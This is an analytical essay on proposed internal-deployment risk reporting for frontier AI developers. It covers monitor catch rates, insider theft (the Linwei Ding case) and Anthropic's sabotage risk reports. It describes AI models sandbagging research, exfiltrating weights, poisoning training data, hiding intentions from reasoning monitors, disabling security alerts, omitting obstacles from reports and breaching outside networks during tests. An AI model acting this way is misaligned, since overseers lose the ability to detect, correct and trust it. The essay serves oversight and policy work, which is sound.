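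One proposal is to use "comprehension audits" to check whether people still understand the work they approve. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research or code and ask the staff responsible to explain it without help from AI. Staff who could not explain it would have to stop work on it until they could. The results would be useful in a risk report because they show whether human approval is a meaningful check. Passing would not rule out sabotage, however, because a team may understand a system's design and still miss a small, deliberate flaw.

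Delaney and colleagues also want reports to summarise the security measures that would limit the damage from a misbehaving model, and any relevant breaches. A breach should reduce confidence in measures that seemed adequate as described. If AI models run some of the security measures, the developer must assess those models as well. Reports should also give the results of adversarial tests of the safeguards.

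### Why a monitor's catch rate needs its false-alarm rate

No company can have people read everything its agents do, so AI models often do the first check. Delaney and colleagues ask for two figures on these monitors: the share of known bad behaviour that they flag, and how often they raise false alarms. The first figure is not enough on its own, because a monitor that flagged every action would catch all the bad behaviour but be useless. A developer may still prefer to give only that figure.

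Suppose that an internal model takes a million actions in a month and 10 of them are harmful. A monitor with an 80% catch rate flags eight of the 10. If it also flags 0.1% of the harmless actions, it raises about 1,000 false alarms. Only one alert in 126 is then real. In general:

share of alerts that are real = true alerts ÷ (true alerts + false alarms)

The developer can make the monitor more or less sensitive, which usually improves one rate and worsens the other. The table shows three possible settings for the same million actions.

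| Catch rate | False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 10 | About 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 8 | About 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 50% | 0.001% | 5 | About 10 | 33% |

The best setting depends on how many alerts people can investigate. If each takes five minutes, the middle setting requires 84 hours of work a month. A team that can investigate only 100 of these alerts, chosen at random, would on average find fewer than one of the eight harmful actions. That team would do better with the least sensitive setting, although it catches only half of the harmful actions.

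A second check can reduce the work. If it dismissed 95% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the true alerts, staff would have about 57 alerts to investigate, of which seven would be real. But the overall catch rate would fall to 72%, which is the figure a report should give. Incomplete coverage also lowers the catch rate. A monitor that covers 70% of activity and catches 80% of the harmful actions within it will catch about 56% of all harmful actions, if they are equally common in the activity it does not cover.

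A developer can measure the catch rate only on bad behaviour it already knows about, so the real rate may be lower for a model that tries to avoid detection. The developer should also report how quickly people respond to alerts.

### Where misbehaviour ends and malfunction begins

Delaney and colleagues have a good practical reason to exclude plain errors from their guide. Coding agents make so many mistakes that listing them all would make the serious cases hard to find.

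Error and misbehaviour are hard to tell apart because the difference depends on why the model acted, which is often unclear. Infobae describes an OpenAI agent that disabled security alerts after a user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took the instruction to include notifications from the monitoring system. On that explanation, the incident was a misunderstanding and falls outside the guide's definition of misbehaviour. But a model trying to escape monitoring could have done the same thing.

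The model's own reasoning may not settle the question, since Chan and colleagues warn that models can give misleading explanations or justify an action afterwards. Behaviour can also be ambiguous without such an explanation. According to Mowshowitz's commentary, GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. This could be deception or poor reporting.

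The exclusion also conflicts with the low threshold for logs of misbehaviour. If staff have to decide that an incident was intentional before they record it, they will leave out many of the warning signs the log is meant to collect. They also have an incentive to call an embarrassing incident a malfunction. It would be better for developers to log every case in which a model bypassed a control, exceeded its permissions or concealed something important, whatever the apparent reason. They would record the suspected cause separately, with their confidence in it, and could change it later without removing the incident.

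The report should still include some information about ordinary errors, because subtle sabotage can look just like them. Chan and colleagues propose the metric that would help most here, but the guide does not adopt it. The company would take a random sample of AI-generated code and analyses and record any defects, how serious they were, what review the work had received and when someone found the problem.

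Summary figures would be enough for the regulator. If serious defects were three times as common in code for safety tests as in similar code elsewhere, the developer would have to investigate, even if each defect looked innocent on its own. The explanation might be that safety tests are harder to write or that the safety team checks its code more carefully. But a developer that discarded all malfunctions before writing its report would miss the pattern.

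## What to record about human insiders

Internal AI models make dishonest employees harder to guard against for two reasons, according to Delaney and colleagues. A model is a powerful tool that lets one malicious insider do far more damage, and it is also worth stealing or tampering with. A biologist who wants an unreleased model's help with a pathogen only needs permission to use it, while an engineer who plans to sell the weights has to reach the files but may never use the model. A risk report has to cover both kinds of insider, and the useful evidence is different for each.

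### What the model adds to an insider's abilities

An insider's means are their own skills and resources plus the help the model provides. A developer can't measure the skills of a traitor it hasn't identified, so most of the evidence is about the model. Delaney and colleagues want developers to report the model's scores on tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test and Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, alongside those of public models. They also want controlled experiments on "uplift", which is how much better people perform a dangerous task with the model than without it.

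*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet without AI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers.

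The main measure was how many people completed all three tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five without it (6.6%).

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

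So few people finished the core sequence that the confidence interval for the main result runs from about a quarter of the success rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. A developer that reported "no significant uplift" from such a trial would be telling the truth, but the regulator would learn very little. The developer should decide before the trial how much uplift would be too much, and report the whole interval afterwards.

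The trial also can't show what AI does for experts. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can spot wrong answers and ask better questions, so they may get more out of a model than novices do. But experts also need less help to begin with. The trial's models are old, with the newest released in August 2025, and the researchers caution against using their results to estimate the worst case. Nor does the trial measure what an internal model adds to public ones, because its control group had no AI at all. Delaney and colleagues cite a more suitable design from Anthropic, which tested a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview on virology protocols against both Claude Opus 4.6 and people working without AI.

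The laboratory trial took eight weeks, but a developer that introduces a much more capable model has only 14 days to update its safety case. Its first report on the model will therefore have to rely mostly on benchmarks. Strong benchmark scores did not lead to much practical success for the novices in the trial, so the developer should treat the first report as provisional and give a date for the results of any longer study.

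The company should also choose study participants who resemble its own staff. A malicious employee of an AI company is more likely to be a good programmer than to be a novice biologist. In one possible experiment, engineers would try to get past a copy of the company's security, with the internal model and with a public one. This would be more relevant to the risk from most insiders than another study of undergraduates.

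Finally, Delaney and colleagues ask whether the model refuses clearly harmful requests even from authorised staff, and how well it resists jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Good results are reassuring about most employees, but they don't apply to people who have a helpful-only version or can fine-tune the model to stop refusing. A report that gives a refusal rate should therefore also give the number of people who can avoid the refusals.

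### Vetting, violations and flagged staff

Delaney and colleagues want the developer to report on motive by summarising its background checks for high-risk jobs and recording every case in which staff or contractors broke security rules, whether or not they meant harm. They also want the developer to describe how it identifies, reviews and responds to worrying behaviour, and to say how many people it flagged.

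*We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a 2025 commentary by Martin and Mercer for the British defence think tank RUSI, divides measures against insider risk into two kinds. "Pre-trust" measures, such as background checks, come before a person gets access, and "in-trust" measures, such as monitoring and support, come afterwards. A developer needs both, because someone who was honest when hired may later develop a grievance, run into debt or meet a recruiter from a foreign intelligence service.

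Describing these measures is much easier than showing that they work. In their longer paper, Martin and Mercer call personnel security an immature discipline and write that the evidence for many of its practices is limited. Practitioners struggle to find valid warning signs even in people, according to the RUSI commentary.

The number of flagged staff is hard to interpret on its own. Delaney and colleagues count a low number as evidence of safety if vetting is thorough, but a company that barely looks will also report few cases, as with logs of model misbehaviour. Readers also need to know how many people the company reviewed, whether colleagues or software raised the concerns, and what each review concluded.

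Delaney and colleagues ask for these totals only as far as employment and privacy law allows. A total can still identify someone in a small group. If Calder, the invented developer, has four people with access to model weights and reports that it flagged one of them, colleagues may guess who it was. Calder could avoid this by giving one figure for its whole staff, or by writing "fewer than five".

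A developer should explain in its report how it keeps protected whistleblower disclosures out of its insider-risk programme. In the company's logs, an employee who copies safety documents for the attorney general may look just like one who copies them for a competitor. California's law protects many such disclosures, and a company that flagged whistleblowers as insider threats would discourage others from coming forward.

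### Who has which kind of access

The most useful figures on opportunity are probably simple head counts. Delaney and colleagues want approximate numbers of employees and contractors for each type of access, and the criteria for granting it. The types differ in what they let a malicious person do:

- Ordinary use lets an insider ask for help with a weapon or an attack, but the model may refuse and the company may read the conversation.
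- A helpful-only version gives the same help without the refusals.
- Fine-tuning lets an insider remove refusals or train hidden behaviour into a model that colleagues will use.
- Access to the weights lets an insider copy the model and run it elsewhere, beyond the company's control. This includes the weights of retired models that are still highly capable.

The report should count everyone who can access the model weights, including people who could give themselves access. If Calder lets four people read the weights, but six administrators can add names to that list, then ten people can get the weights. The report should also state how many people used their access in the past quarter, because those who didn't probably don't need it.

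Requiring a second person to approve sensitive operations can reduce the risk much further, as long as the approver pays attention. Suppose again that one employee in a thousand would steal a model. If ten people can each copy the weights alone, there is about a 1% chance that at least one of them would. If every copy needs two of the ten, and their honesty is independent, the chance that at least two are dishonest is about 1 in 22,000. But if approvers pass 5% of the requests they should refuse, the chance that one of the ten is dishonest and gets a copy approved on the first request is about 1 in 2,000, and it rises if the thief can keep asking. The regulator therefore needs to know how often approvers fail, which a company can measure by submitting some unjustified requests as a test.

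Delaney and colleagues also ask whether the company logs every interaction with its internal models and looks for unusual patterns. The developer should add whether anyone being monitored can switch off the logging or edit the logs.

Some insiders act under pressure, so the guide covers training to recognise phishing and coercion, and confidential channels for staff who believe someone is targeting them. A blackmailed employee is unlikely to use such a channel if they would lose their job for doing so. If nobody reported anything in a quarter, it would help to know whether staff trust the channel.

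### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

A well-documented case shows how many of these indicators a thief can evade. Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 as a software engineer for its AI data centres, and his job gave him access to confidential designs. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft* (2024) summarises an indictment alleging that he began uploading files to a personal cloud account in May 2022. About three weeks later, the head of a young Chinese technology company emailed him about a job as its chief technology officer. By May 2023, he had also founded his own AI company, allegedly without Google's knowledge.

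Google used data loss prevention software, which looks for confidential material leaving the network. Ding allegedly got around it by copying text into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDF files and uploading those. In December 2023, another employee allegedly scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it appear that he was at work while he was in China.

In January 2026, a jury convicted a former Google engineer of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Prosecutors presented evidence that he had taken more than 2,000 pages.

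In August, the judge overturned Ding's espionage convictions because the evidence did not prove that he knew or intended that his thefts would benefit the Chinese government, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The theft convictions stood. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding* reported that on 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison, considering the standard range of zero to six months too lenient. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The Justice Department is appealing the decision to overturn the espionage convictions, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

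Ding took designs for chips, networks and software. Model weights are far too large to move through a notes application, so the case is only a partial guide to model theft, but it is still a useful test of the indicators.

| Indicator | What it would probably have registered |
|---|---|
| Background check before hiring | Nothing, because the alleged uploads began about three years after Google hired him |
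| Number of staff with access | Ding, as one authorised employee among many |
| Logs of model use | Nothing, because he took documents |
| Multi-person approval | Nothing, if his job required him to read the files |
| Data loss prevention | A working system, although he allegedly evaded it |
| Penetration test based on a malicious insider | The weakness, if the testers had tried a similar trick |
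| Security violations and breaches | The theft, but only after Google discovered it |

A Google employee uploaded files to a private account for almost a year, and a report that listed Google's safeguards would have looked reassuring during that time. The best chance of catching the uploads early was to notice that they kept happening. Delaney and colleagues mention detecting unusual patterns only in logs of model use. Developers should also look for them in transfers of code, documents and weights.

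The guide also has no indicator for undeclared outside jobs or for conflicts between badge records and login locations. Either might have raised questions about Ding. A developer could require people with high-risk access to declare other work, and could report how many undeclared roles it found. Travel checks need more care, because a rule that flagged staff for visiting family abroad would mostly flag innocent people and could be discriminatory.

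The overturned convictions are a good reason to record conduct separately from motive for people as well as for models. After an 11-day trial, the evidence proved what Ding took but not that he meant to help a government. A company's security team will usually have much less evidence, and it shouldn't have to decide whether someone is a spy before reporting that they took confidential files.

### Safeguards that a developer can make public

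Details such as the size of transfer that sets off an alarm belong in the confidential annex. But Delaney and colleagues also count strong deterrence as evidence that staff lack a motive, and safeguards deter only people who know about them. A company could tell its staff and the public that it logs all access to weights and that every copy needs two approvals. Disclosing this would give a thief little help and might deter some people from trying.

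Companies can also publish what their safeguards don't cover. In its February 2026 risk report, quoted by Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic stated that "sophisticated insiders" were outside the scope of ASL-3, a security standard in its Responsible Scaling Policy. It wrote that defending against them would require "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Delaney and colleagues give the example of an insider who works with a foreign intelligence service.

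An intelligence service would probably have assumed what Anthropic admitted, so the admission did little harm to Anthropic's security. The admission matters a great deal for a safety case, because Martin and Mercer think that insiders directed by a capable outside group have the greatest potential to cause harm. If access controls won't stop such a person from stealing the weights, the developer has few other arguments left. Vetting is unreliable, since Delaney and colleagues concede that foreign agents are difficult to catch even with world-class personnel security. Evidence of low uplift doesn't help either, because a thief may need no help from the model. The developer would have to state plainly that this risk remains and explain why it thinks the benefits of using the model justify it.

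A report that describes insiders as "sophisticated" would have to define the term. Ding's alleged method used a notes application and required patience but little technical skill. Readers would learn more from a description of the most capable insider the company has tested its safeguards against, including that person's access, skills and outside help.

### The case for including outside hackers

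Delaney and colleagues exclude hackers without inside help because, they argue, an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a public one. This is plausible, since a company that sells a model has to run it at large scale, often in many data centres, while an internal model may stay on fewer machines. But research systems change constantly and many people work on them, which could make them harder to secure, so which model is easier to steal would depend on the company.

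Even if both models are equally hard to steal, the risk of theft depends on how often people try. Suppose each serious attempt has a 1% chance of success. If hackers make two attempts a year on the public model and ten on the more capable internal one, the chance of at least one theft is about 2% for the public model and 10% for the internal one. A thief who gets the internal model also gains abilities that nobody outside the company has. The guide otherwise calls for developers to report this kind of marginal risk.

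Hackers are hard to distinguish from insiders in practice. If a hacker tricks an engineer into revealing a password, the logs will show the hacker's activity as the engineer's, even though the engineer did not knowingly help. The guide's phishing indicators already cover such attacks, although its scope formally excludes them.

The best argument for the exclusion is that developers already describe their defences against hackers in the documents that California and the European Code require. Repeating this every quarter would be wasteful. A page in the annex would be enough if it listed where the internal weights are stored, any protections weaker than the public model's, and any serious attempts to steal the internal weights since the last report.

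### Whether a model is an insider too

The guide treats models and people as separate sources of harm. Pistillo and colleagues argue in their memorandum for the US government that the insider risk from a misaligned model with authorised access can be "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from a person. They point out that most existing insider rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so the rules may not cover models. The memorandum concerns government agencies and their contractors, but AI developers also give models access to sensitive systems.

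Whether a model counts as an insider depends partly on the definition. According to Martin and Mercer, Britain's National Protective Security Authority until 2023 defined an insider as a person who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. The definition now includes anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. If it applied to models as well as people, nearly every internal model would be an insider, and nobody would have to establish intent.

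Models and people differ in ways that affect the evidence. Employees vary in character, but agents running the same model are likely to share its flaws, so one bad tendency could appear across the whole company at once. People can also carry a hard drive out of the building, while most AI systems still have little ability to act on physical objects, according to RUSI's commentary. People have rights to privacy, which is a practical reason to keep evidence about them in a separate document.

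Security practice for people is also too weak to copy in full. If specialists struggle to recognise warning signs in humans, the same methods may work no better on models. The RUSI commentary predicts that AI insiders will be harder to find than human ones.

Pistillo and colleagues want organisations to define in advance which behaviours would disqualify a model from authorised access, with procedures for containing it, revoking its permissions and reviewing the case. Delaney and colleagues don't ask for this, and adding it would improve the guide. It would be especially useful at a company that relies on a model for most of its programming, where managers would be reluctant to withdraw the model after an incident.

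The two parts of a risk report could remain separate but draw on a single register of access. Many coding agents work under an engineer's login, so a log may show the engineer's name for something the agent did. If a file leaves the network, investigators may not know whether a person or a model moved it. The register would list every account, who or what can act through it, its permissions and the employee responsible for it. If one of the four Calder engineers who can access the weights runs an agent under her login, Calder should report that four people and one model have access.

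## Anthropic's risk reports measured against the proposal

Delaney and colleagues based many of their recommendations on assessments that developers such as Anthropic had already published, so Anthropic's reports should do well against the guide. They mostly do on risks from models acting on their own, but the public reports contain much less about human insiders. Anthropic also later had to correct parts of what it had recorded.

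### What the policy commits Anthropic to report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) assessed the company's models as of summer 2025, as practice for obligations that might come later. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. Anthropic (2026) explained, when it published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February, that it was finding it harder to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automated research, and that its assessments had become more subjective than it liked.

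Two weeks later, Anthropic made such reports a regular commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It promised to publish:

- A full report every three to six months. This covers all public models, and any internal model that Anthropic judges could pose significant risks beyond those of its public ones. At a minimum, that includes any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.
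- A discussion of each new internal model in this category, within 30 days of deciding that the model belongs there.
- A review, in the next full report, of decisions to use such models between reports, including whether those decisions still look reasonable.

Delaney and colleagues set a stricter timetable, with a report every quarter and only 14 days for an update, though they don't ask for a review of past decisions. Anthropic's 30 days also begin only when it decides that a model is in scope, which may be well after staff start to use it. Staff got access to Mythos Preview on 24 February, the day the policy took effect. If Anthropic had put the model in scope that day, its discussion would have been due by 26 March. It published one on 7 April, which met the deadline only if it made the decision on or after 8 March. Anthropic changed its approach to these updates in May, and by 8 July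 the policy was at version 3.4.

The policy is more demanding than the guide on acceptable risk. Delaney and colleagues cite the policy in support of their marginal-risk test, but version 3.0 requires Anthropic to assess the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. Anthropic may still argue that competitors' models make its contribution small. If that argument is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must approve the report. This makes it harder for Anthropic to overlook a rising public baseline.

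Anthropic's filings under state laws such as SB 53 are separate from its risk reports, which use the company's own definition of catastrophic risk. Readers therefore cannot tell from a public report what Anthropic submitted to California.

### The case that Opus 4.6 would not commit sabotage

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first under the new policy. It covers sabotage by AI models, automated research, and the production of chemical or biological weapons, with separate chapters for novel and non-novel weapons. It has no separate chapter on cyberattacks. Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty, and the other three risks as very low.

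The sabotage chapter matches the guide most closely and is nearly identical to the separate report of 10 February. It concentrates on Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model and the one its staff used most. Anthropic mainly looked for "coherent" misaligned goals, meaning dangerous goals that a model pursues consistently in many situations. Its argument rests on four claims.

| Claim | Main evidence | Weakness that Anthropic admits |
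|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training methods are unlikely to produce such goals | Wide use of the similar Opus 4.5 had brought no serious warning signs | The argument fails for a model that differs greatly from earlier ones |
| Tests found no sign of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Simulated scenarios, study of the model's internals, monitoring of early use and outside testing | Situations outside the tests could still bring out misbehaviour |
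| The model could not have hidden such goals | It rarely managed a covert task unnoticed, and auditors caught most models that researchers had deliberately misaligned | The audits used weaker models |
| The model lacks the skills for ambitious sabotage under existing safeguards | None of 16 staff thought it could replace an entry-level researcher within three months | The model had reached the top of most automated research tests |

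Some of this evidence is weaker than it first appears. To check whether training rewarded the pursuit of power, Anthropic had Opus 4.5 score each training task from 0 to 100. No task scored above 18, apart from a few on which the grader failed to run. But the grader had been trained in a similar way, and Anthropic had no precise definition of the property it was measuring.

In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a hidden side task during ordinary work, Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when its reasoning was monitored. Anthropic concluded that a similarly skilled model with a real hidden goal would almost certainly be caught. That is plausible if the model must succeed many times, since its chance of succeeding even twice in a row would be about 3%, but a model that needed to succeed only once would have nearly a one in five chance. Anthropic lists three routes to disaster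 that require few harmful actions, although it expects each of those actions to be difficult. It also concedes that the test is not strong evidence.

The audits of deliberately misaligned models are more convincing. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic. In an earlier study, the automated auditor found the planted behaviour in seven of ten models without human help. One of the three models it missed was quietly doing poor research, which could be mistaken for a lack of ability.

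METR read an unredacted version of the separate sabotage report, and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found most of the evidence clearly presented. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was more critical, finding that Anthropic had not adequately supported its rating of very low.

### How much depends on motive

Anthropic then considers eight routes by which sabotage could lead to a later catastrophe. Six are inside the company:

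- doing deliberately poor work on safety research;
- sabotaging a few important experiments;
- planting weaknesses in code for later models to exploit;
- poisoning the training data of later models;
- copying model weights to an outside server;
- running an unauthorised copy of the model on Anthropic's own computers.

The other two are sabotage at another AI developer and manipulation of a government's decisions.

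For each route, Anthropic rates how much protection comes from the model's lack of inclination and how much from monitoring, which correspond closely to motive and opportunity in the guide. Lack of inclination gets the higher rating on four routes and the same rating as monitoring on the other four. The case therefore depends most on motive, the factor that developers are worst at measuring. Anthropic was open about this for deliberately poor research, where it rates the protection from monitoring as weak. It thought such behaviour was unlikely to make an experiment take more than four times as long, because people still took part in all critical research.

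The monitoring figures help explain the modest ratings. For more than 90% of employees, an AI supervisor checks at least 10% of the code edits and commands produced by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In a test on 187 artificial attacks, the supervisor caught 91%. If it examined exactly 10% of actions, each on its own, it would catch about 9% of isolated harmful actions. At that rate, a model that took 20 such actions in separate sessions would have an 85% chance of triggering at least one alert. The real figures should be higher, because 10% is a minimum and the supervisor also reads the earlier actions in a session. But the calculation fits Anthropic's conclusion that it would probably detect a model that attempted many suspicious actions.

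An alert still has to reach someone who recognises the problem. The supervisor raises about 10,000 alerts a week. A second model removes common false alarms, a third summarises the rest, and a researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. Anthropic had not tested the second model's filtering or the whole system end to end, so the 91% describes only the first stage. Anthropic also admits that most users let the agent change code without asking, and that people who do review its commands are easily fooled.

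### Which cells of the table Anthropic fills

Set against the guide's table, the public report of February looks like this:

| | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model acting on its own | **Full.** Coding and research tests, a staff survey, covert tasks and the ability to reason without writing it down | **Full.** Simulated scenarios, honeypots, reward hacking, study of internals and audits of misaligned models | **Full on monitoring, thin elsewhere.** Uses, coverage and catch rates, but no false-alarm rate and little on permissions |
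| Human insider | **Thin.** Chapters on weapons that concern individuals, small groups and better-resourced teams, with no category for staff | **Empty.** No vetting procedures, rule violations or number of flagged staff in the account of security | **Thin.** Ten security controls, including a second person's approval for access to weights, but no head counts |

Anthropic may have evidence that would fill the gaps in the row on insiders. Delaney and colleagues want most such evidence put in a confidential annex, and Anthropic withheld one appendix for public safety reasons. But Anthropic promises to share its unredacted reports with staff who have regular clearance, which is a good reason to keep evidence about insiders in a separate document.

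Anthropic's security standard excludes "sophisticated" insiders, which is a more serious problem. A footnote defines them as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. Because this definition depends on access rather than skill, the exclusion covers the employees best placed to steal a model.

### Eleven months without filters

In its second risk report, published in August, Anthropic disclosed a failure that belongs in the row on insiders. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where people give feedback on its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

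This was internal use under the IAPS definition, because contractors had models with fewer safeguards than customers got. The February report, published while the gap was still open, listed the filters among Anthropic's protections and rated the risk from non-novel weapons as very low. Anthropic had not noticed the problem, and it retroactively raised the rating in August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the personal blog ai.rud.is.

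Delaney and colleagues ask how many employees and contractors can use model versions with reduced filters. To answer that question in February, Anthropic would have had to check which platforms ran the filters, and it might have found the gap two months earlier. A description of safeguards can easily be copied from one document to the next without such a check.

The August report also strengthened the case for regular reporting. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of such reports, wrote that Anthropic had disclosed much that it did not have to, some of it alarming. His moderately favourable view assumed that Anthropic had not left out the worst. The August report revealed an internal model, Model 2, that Anthropic had no plans to release. Without a risk report, outsiders might never have learned that it existed.

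### How quickly the February case went out of date

Anthropic's February report lists 13 claims on which the sabotage case depends, with examples of what would undermine each one. The examples include a score above 60% on SHADE-Arena, a high-risk use of a new model that fewer than 25 technical staff can properly observe, and a gain in reasoning ability equal to at least three months of progress at the early-2025 pace. Reed and colleagues had found that none of the three model reports they graded in 2025 stated what would change the developer's conclusions.

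Mythos Preview probably met the condition on reasoning almost at once. Anthropic had stated in the report that none of its internal models was more capable than Opus 4.6. That cannot have stayed true for long after staff got the new model, and the published case then no longer covered the company's most powerful model.

Anthropic's stopgap was the 24-hour review before its internal agents could use the model. Delaney and colleagues note that the review included a check for sandbagging on tests of dangerous capabilities. The review was stricter than the February report required. In that report, Anthropic had accepted small-scale use of new models before an assessment was complete, as long as people or monitors oversaw anything that could affect the outside world.

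The longer assessment, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), followed on 7 April. It has separate sections on how Anthropic monitors training, how well the model keeps secrets, and how carefully and decisively it acts. Several of these abilities would help a model conceal sabotage, so the update's evidence on means is closer to what the guide recommends.

### The accidental training on chains of thought

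The update also disclosed an error in how Anthropic had trained Mythos Preview. Delaney and colleagues count at least two independent incidents in which Anthropic accidentally trained models against their chains of thought, meaning that the content of a model's written reasoning influenced its rewards. The incidents affected Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Such training can make reasoning less informative without making behaviour any safer. Suppose a model writes that it will cheat on a task and then cheats. If the grader sees the reasoning and lowers the score, the model may learn to stop cheating, or it may learn only to stop writing about it. In the second case, a monitor that reads the reasoning would miss the cheating. Anthropic said it was uncertain how much the error had affected Mythos Preview's reasoning in general.

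The incident contradicts the February report in the case of Opus 4.6. Anthropic wrote that it did not train models in ways that directly encouraged their reasoning to look a particular way. It said the main indirect influence that it knew of was early training on transcripts from older models, which traced back to models with some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic may have believed this at the time, but a reader would have taken it as a fact about the model.

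Several arguments in the sabotage case depend on the model's reasoning being readable. Anthropic thought that a model trying to copy its weights out of the company would very likely have to make its plan obvious in its written reasoning. It also expected a model that deliberately did poor research to discuss its intentions often enough for monitors or users to notice. If training had taught Opus 4.6 to leave such remarks out, both arguments would be weaker, and so would the evidence on opportunity as well as motive.

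The error in training does not affect all of the evidence. Anthropic had replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase and found that its performance did not suffer, which suggests that the model was not hiding useful information in its choice of words. Anthropic had also warned that models often leave important things out of their written reasoning, and it relied on the narrower claim that a model cannot carry out a complicated chain of thought without writing it down. An error in training could make a model leave more out of its written reasoning without making it able to carry out a complicated chain of thought unwritten.

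Alex Mallen and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote in April that the repeated errors demonstrated inadequate processes. The repetition is the strongest part of their criticism, because two independent mistakes affecting three models are harder to explain as bad luck in a large, fast-changing training system than one mistake would be. They suggest that Anthropic had no reliable way to keep graders from seeing the reasoning.

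In its defence, Anthropic found and published the Mythos Preview error. But Delaney and colleagues ask whether training has made reasoning harder to monitor, and a developer unaware of an error will honestly answer no. A better question for the guide would be how the developer checked, and in what share of training the graders could see the reasoning.

### The July breaches as a test of the reports

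On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during evaluations. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the incidents dated back to April and involved misconfigured tests of Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model.

None of the eight routes in the February report describes a model leaving a test and entering a third party's network. Anthropic defined sabotage as a model using its access within an organisation to tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions, which does not cover this case. Anthropic also treated evaluations as a source of evidence about danger and did not consider that an evaluation could itself cause harm.

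Anthropic did warn about the underlying behaviour in the February report. Opus 4.6 had sometimes taken risky actions without permission, including sending emails and aggressively acquiring the tokens that give access to computer systems. Anthropic attributed this to eagerness to finish tasks and thought it unlikely to contribute to any of the eight routes. Even if that judgement was right, eagerness combined with a badly configured test could cause harm by a route not on the list.

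The breaches count against Anthropic's claim that its eight routes, and others with similar causes and safeguards, covered the vast majority of the relevant risk. They do not prove that the rating for Opus 4.6 was wrong. They involved later models, and Anthropic had cautioned that its case would not automatically extend to those models. The rating also concerned catastrophes, and the three break-ins were far less serious.

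A report that followed the IAPS guide might have missed the danger too. The guide excludes plain malfunctions, and a developer could easily put a misconfigured test in that category. Its indicators do include network segmentation, which means separating systems so that a problem in one cannot spread to others. A developer that applied this to its test environments would have to establish whether a model under test could reach the internet. The guide should add a specific mention of test environments.

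The guide is clearer about what should happen afterwards. A significant unforeseen incident requires a new safety case within 14 days, which meant by 13 August if counted from the public disclosure. Anthropic published its second risk report one day later, on 14 August. But it must have discovered the breaches before it disclosed them, so by the guide's standard the report was probably more than one day late.

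In that report, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. The timing suggests that the breaches contributed. There is more direct evidence in the September system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, where Anthropic linked the same change to disclosures of this kind. Anthropic also rated the risk from automated research low in August, up from very low in February, although ai.rud.is describes that rating as unchanged.

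The size of these changes is hard to judge. In its February sabotage chapter, Anthropic attached no probability to "very low", so a move to "low" could mean that the estimated risk had doubled or grown tenfold. A rough probability range would let readers compare one report with the next, even if Anthropic had little confidence in the exact figures.

In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic also announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Version 3.0 of its policy requires the next risk report to cover noteworthy changes in safeguards, including temporary ones, and to explain how they affect the overall level of risk.

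## OpenAI: the incidents of 2026 and the safety cases that followed

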